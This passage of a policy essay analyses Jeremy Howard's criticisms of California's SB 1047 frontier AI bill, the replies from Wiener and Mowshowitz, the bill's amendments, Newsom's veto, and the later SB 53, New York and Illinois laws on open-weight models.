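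A court would probably have rejected that reading. The definition requires only that outputs *can* influence an environment, and a predicted word can do so as soon as someone connects the model to anything. California based its wording on a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. That definition lists "predictions" first among its examples of outputs, but the Senate committee cut the examples because it thought them unnecessary. It would also be strange for a law that sets duties before training begins not to cover the stage that uses nearly all the computing.

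Howard's emphasis on base models has also become dated. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their first stage of training. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. A rule based only on the base model would now miss more of what makes a model capable than it would have in 2024.

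If the bill did cover base models, Howard argued, their developers could never show that they were safe to release, because anyone can change what a released model does with little additional training. His example was Qwen 2, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Answers from Alibaba's chat version denied that Taiwan had ever been a country and called the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang a lie. Other developers fine-tuned Qwen 2 into a model called Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Dolphin's answers called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of an estimated one million people or more in Xinjiang.

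Wiener had recently proposed that the original developer should stop being liable once somebody fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train it. Dolphin used less than one eight-hundredth of that, so Alibaba would have remained responsible for answers that contradicted its own. Howard pointed out that Western readers would welcome this change to the model's answers and the Chinese Communist Party would not, and that the same technique serves either side. Answer.AI's software had made such changes cheaper three months earlier.

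The Dolphin example is good evidence that the 25 percent threshold was far too high, but weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. By Howard's account, Dolphin's developers started from the Qwen 2 *base* model, so they skipped Alibaba's political training rather than undoing it. The base model's training data presumably already included material about Xinjiang, and fine-tuning determined which account the model gave. Teaching a model to design a weapon when it lacks the underlying knowledge is different and usually much harder.

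SB 1047 allowed a developer to release a model without guaranteeing that it was safe. The developer had to *reasonably* exclude hazardous capabilities, and one who couldn't do that could still release the model unless an unreasonable risk remained. The developer of an open-weight model could hire experts to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks and see how far they got. If the experts made no progress, cheap fine-tuning by strangers would be much less worrying, and release could be lawful.

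If the experts succeeded, Howard's argument would apply in full, because no safeguard on a downloadable model would hold and the developer would have to keep the weights private. So the bill would have prevented the open release of models that tests showed to be dangerous, and perhaps of borderline ones. Terms such as "come close" and "comparably severe" were vague enough that a cautious company might also have kept a harmless model private. These limits would have hurt open-source AI, but much less than the total block that Howard predicted.

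Howard complained in April that the bill covered too many models and in June that it covered almost none. Both complaints can be right only if the bill was ambiguous, with one reading too broad and the other too narrow. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars has to plan for the broad reading, so the ambiguity alone could do harm. Even on the broad reading, the computing threshold excluded the low-risk open models that Howard mentioned in April. Only the clause about equivalent performance could have brought them in, and only in later years.

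### Regulating deployment instead of release

Howard wanted the law to regulate the deployment of AI models but not their release, a distinction the bill did not make. *Release* means giving other people a model's weights and code. *Deployment* means running them in a working system, such as ChatGPT.

Howard reasoned that a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them and connects the output to something. For the same reason, he objected to requiring shutdown controls before training. He made an exception for developers who connect a partly trained model to outside systems. He counted that as deployment and wanted the law to cover it, even inside a company.

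The small change to the text would have replaced "artificial intelligence model" with "artificial intelligence system" and "covered model" with "covered system", and applied the threshold to the combined computing of every model in the system. The operator of a system can test how it behaves, monitor its inputs and outputs, and give people a way to appeal its decisions. Meta could then publish a model without being responsible for everyone who altered it, while anyone who built a large service on the model would have to make that service safe.

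Without this change, Howard expected open-source work to leave California and Americans to rely more on Chinese models. The second prediction came true even though the governor vetoed SB 1047. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, and nine of them are Chinese. A restrictive state law was therefore evidently not the main thing holding American open models back.

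### A definition written for systems

Two days after the essay, Howard thought he had found the source of the problem. In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) reports that the state legislature's privacy committee told him the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill to give California law one standard definition of AI. Every text that AB 2885's drafters had drawn on defined an AI *system*, but SB 1047 used the definition for models. Howard took this as confirmation that his proposed change fitted the definition's original purpose.

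Howard was right about the mismatch, which is common. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's and leave the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose a distinction close to Howard's, in which a model consists of trained weights and an architecture, and a system adds an interface and other components.

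But the mismatch in SB 1047 did not start with AB 2885, because the March 20 version of Wiener's bill already applied very similar OECD-style wording to models, before the Senate committee revised it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) also explains that the common definition was a starting point, which other bills could narrow for their own purposes. The history shows careless drafting but no intent to regulate systems, and SB 1047's computing threshold and its duties before training suggest that it was meant to regulate models.

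A clear boundary would not settle who should be responsible either. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court blamed the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, for its obscene output because components they had built around the model had led it to produce that output. That ruling fits Howard's approach. In Italy, however, the data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The model's weights may still have contained the data, which changes to the service could not remove.

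In his June 19 post, Howard also conceded that a rule for systems "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm with the model" and would only keep well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. This contradicts what he had argued two days earlier, that exempting the release of models would not reduce safety and that his change would deliver the protections Wiener wanted, because preventing deliberate misuse was one of the bill's main purposes.

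Howard said a state could effectively ban the release of large models, which would give it more control but leave only employees of big technology companies with full access. Or it could allow release and accept that more people, good and bad, would have the technology. He called this choice a question of values and complained that no politician had openly addressed it.

That is a more candid argument than the dilemma about definitions, and a better one. But the choice depends on facts as well as values. People who agree about how to weigh freedom against safety may disagree about how much a given model helps an attacker, or how quickly defenders can respond. Howard himself ended his June 17 essay with a factual question about how likely an open superintelligent AI would be to save humanity from extinction.

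### Howard's position in 2026

Howard has kept the same basic view as AI has become more capable. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (Howard and Scarfe, 2026), a March interview for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he told Tim Scarfe that his side had probably won the 2023 argument about extinction. He said his case had never depended on AI being weak. Even if AI became incredibly powerful, he argued, giving one company or government control of it would be the worst response, because people who crave power would then have a single target to capture. Among the risks of current AI, he worried most that people who rely on it would stop becoming more competent.

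In June 2026, Howard wrote about AI systems that help build their own successors. Willison (2026) reproduces the thread, in which Howard opposed slowing this process and wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". But he also proposed that any lab that did favor a slowdown should, if it had the best model, stop using that model for its own frontier research and give everyone else access. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse.

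Howard was wrong to think the frontier would then stand still "by definition", because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to the new leader. The proposal would do more to keep any one lab from pulling far ahead, which has been Howard's main concern since 2023. It also fits his distinction between release and deployment, since it would restrict how a company uses a model internally without requiring anyone to keep the weights secret.

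## How did supporters reply, and what did the amendments, the veto and later laws show?

Supporters of SB 1047 answered Howard well on how few models the bill covered and on its shutdown rule. They were less convincing on fine-tuning, and the legislature's staff doubted that a developer could comply there. Amendments in June and August 2024 addressed several of Howard's complaints, but the final bill still regulated the release of models.

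Senator Wiener does not mention Howard in his two main public letters, but he answers objections that Howard, investors, trade groups and other open-source developers had in common. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill with some changes, replied to Howard by name and went through the April submission point by point.

### How many models the bill covered

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated May 20, Wiener wrote that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements at all". The arithmetic supports this. Llama 3 had used only about a sixteenth of the computing at which the bill applied. In July Meta released a larger version with 405 billion weights, and the usual rule of thumb gives:

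6 × 405 billion weights × 15 trillion fragments of text ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That was still only a little over a third of the threshold, but another increase of that size would have taken Meta past it.

So Howard was wrong that the definition covered many low-risk open models in 2024. Mowshowitz told him so, though he accepted that the definition's breadth could become a reasonable concern in later years. But the calculation does not refute Howard's better argument, that small companies would suffer if Meta stopped publishing the models they build on.

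In June the bill gained a second condition: the computing for a covered model had to cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #69*, thought it plausible that no open model would ever meet it. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more FLOP each year, and state officials had no power to lower the dollar figure. Whether he was right depended on how much companies like Meta would go on spending on models they gave away.

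### Shutdown, liability and leaving the state

Wiener's best answer was about the shutdown requirement. He wrote that developers had to be able to switch off a model only while it was in their possession, and that the duty ended once they published the weights. Yoshua Bengio (2024), an AI researcher who supported the bill, made the same point in Fortune and wrote that the exception was there to let open-source developers comply.

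In July, Wiener wrote to two startup investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, that he had always intended the shutdown requirement to cover only models the developer controlled. He said a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear" (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener, 2024). The June draft was less clear, because it applied that limit to *derivative* models but not to the covered model itself. The final bill applied it to the covered model too.

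On liability, Wiener pointed out that California law already requires developers to take reasonable care, and that anyone harmed by a model can already sue. SB 1047 would have given new powers only to the attorney general. This weakens Howard's suggestion that the bill would newly expose toolmakers to lawsuits. But Wiener overstated his case when he told the investors that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than under existing law, since a developer would have faced both. He also told them that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, although his own May letter had said an imminent threat to public safety could be enough.

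Howard had predicted that open-source work would leave California. Wiener replied that developers could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone developing AI who did business in the state. That is a good answer to fears of an exodus, but it also means that any harm to open-source AI would have spread well beyond California.

Y Combinator claimed that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software such as a search algorithm. Wiener replied that the bill's definition of an AI model was similar to the one in President Biden's executive order on AI and came out of consultation with EU officials. The bill's computing threshold alone refutes Y Combinator's claim. But Wiener's defense does not answer Howard's complaint that the wording was meant for *systems*, because the EU's AI Act uses its version of the wording to define an "AI system".

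### If open weights cannot be made safe

Mowshowitz's strongest reply was to Howard's central argument, that anyone can alter a released model, so no developer can guarantee its safety. In his June 19 post, Howard called this a mathematical necessity and "really (really!) unfortunate". He argued that the law should therefore not require such a guarantee. Mowshowitz agreed that nothing can make a dangerous model safe once its weights are public, but concluded that a safety rule should stop its release. In his view, open-source advocates wanted an exemption from a rule that other developers had to meet, on the grounds that they could not meet it.

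Howard proposed instead to regulate how people use AI. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz objected that once developers have built an unsafe system, the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with it.

This reply is convincing for a model that tests show could help someone kill thousands of people. It is weaker for borderline models, where the benefits of open access might outweigh a small or uncertain risk. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the bill might block some such releases. Bengio also wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and that a democratic process should set the balance of risks and benefits. Howard wanted politicians to face the same choice openly. The sponsors' campaign site was more reassuring. According to its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could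 open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the listed hazardous capabilities.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Mowshowitz admitted that the bill's treatment of derivative models was faulty. In the spring text, a model remained a derivative however much extra training it received. Another company could take Meta's model, spend far more improving it than Meta had spent building it, and leave Meta responsible for the result. Mowshowitz suggested moving responsibility to the new developer once the extra training used about 25 percent as much computing as the original training. Wiener later announced the same threshold, and Howard used the Dolphin example to attack it.

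In June a legislative committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This was 30 percent of the training compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which was slightly worse for the original developer than the earlier rule, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared Howard's doubts about the rule. In *SB 1047* (2024), they compared the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that can begin to change a model's behavior in fine-tuning, a ratio of 65 million to one. The original developer would have to guarantee safety up to the threshold, and the staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Changing a model's behavior is much easier than giving it a new ability to build weapons, but the staff did not know how much fine-tuning the latter would take.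 They proposed letting a new state office revise the threshold from 2027.

### The critics who remained

On August 8, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener together with Hugging Face and the open-source AI group EleutherAI. In the letter, published by Mozilla (2024), they made Howard's argument with a similar example: the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also asked what the bill meant by "reasonable assurance" of safety, which it explained only as less than certainty. Hugging Face was not fully independent of Answer.AI, whose investors included Hugging Face founders.

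The three organizations also feared that startups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor already protected nearly all startups and universities. The organizations' complaint about derivative models was stronger, because a developer still had to find tests that would give reasonable assurance about versions that other people had not yet made.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener the same month. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She also objected to "kill switches", although the June amendments had largely dealt with that problem.

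### What the amendments changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions from June 5 to August 22. The table compares the spring text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed in late August.

| Howard's complaint | Spring text | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition covers too many models | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computing | Yes |
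| Open-source developers cannot shut models down | All copies and derivative models | Only training, and models the developer controls | Yes |
| The law could criminalize honest developers | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause | Yes |
| The original developer answers for other people's fine-tuning | No upper limit | Responsibility moves at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the fine-tuning costs over $10 million | Partly |
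| Nobody can assure that a general tool is safe | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities; later, give "reasonable assurance" | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks | Partly |
| The law should cover systems, not models | Covers models | Covers models | No |
| The law should cover deployment, not release | Duties apply before release | Duties apply before release | No |

The final text also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative model. Read literally, it meant that a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Dolphin would easily have fallen below that threshold. The gap may have been a drafting error, and it would not have freed the original developer entirely, because the developer still had to assess the risks of later modifications and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk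 of "materially enabling" a disaster.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was a real concession. Reasonable care, the familiar standard of negligence law, concerns how a developer behaves rather than what it can promise. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar companies. This standard suited open releases better, though a cautious company might still have worried about how a court would judge the release of weights that could never be recalled.

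Other changes made the bill stricter. The spring text had let developers avoid most duties if they could show early on that a model was safe. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to judge a model's safety before it existed, and the committee removed the exemption. Mowshowitz thought this was a mistake, because the exemption was optional and would have spared models that were expensive but behind the state of the art. The committee also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition, which was the opposite of what Howard wanted.

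Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed, and on August 30 asked the governor to consider the harm it might do to open source.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Two of the reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) are close to Howard's. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Howard had asked in April for rules on high-risk uses of AI. Newsom also thought that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Howard had likewise written in June that harm does not depend on a model's size, citing Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used a simple algorithm and wrongly cut people's welfare payments.

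But Newsom did not mention open source, model weights or fine-tuning in his veto message, or discuss who should be liable when somebody alters a model. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified. His point about small models could even support a broader law than SB 1047. Open-source advocates may have influenced him in private, but he did not endorse the main part of Howard's case in his stated reasons.

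Andrew Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), where he wrote "We won!" and said open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realized. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That criticism is fair, because Newsom did not explain how a law could reach small but dangerous models without burdening many more developers.

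### The laws that followed

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and still regulates models. It also counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so it does not adopt Howard's distinction between release and deployment. This matters much less than it would have under SB 1047, because a developer who publishes the weights of a covered model mainly has to disclose information about the model and its risks. SB 53 has no shutdown rule and does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

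New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can meet these duties whether or not it publishes its weights, although the prospect of an audit may make some companies more careful about publishing them.

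Large American companies kept releasing open weights after SB 53 took effect. Google, for example, released its Gemma 4 models in April 2026. But these are much smaller than Google's main Gemini models and probably far below the threshold, so their release is weak evidence of how a company would treat a covered model.

These releases can't show what SB 1047 would have done, because they were made under a law that mainly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 could have forbidden a release. A fall in American open releases would not have proved Howard right either, since companies also keep weights private to protect their revenue. A real test would have required a company that wanted to publish a model above the threshold and had to decide, after testing the model, whether the remaining risk was reasonable. Because of the veto, no company had to make that decision under SB 1047.
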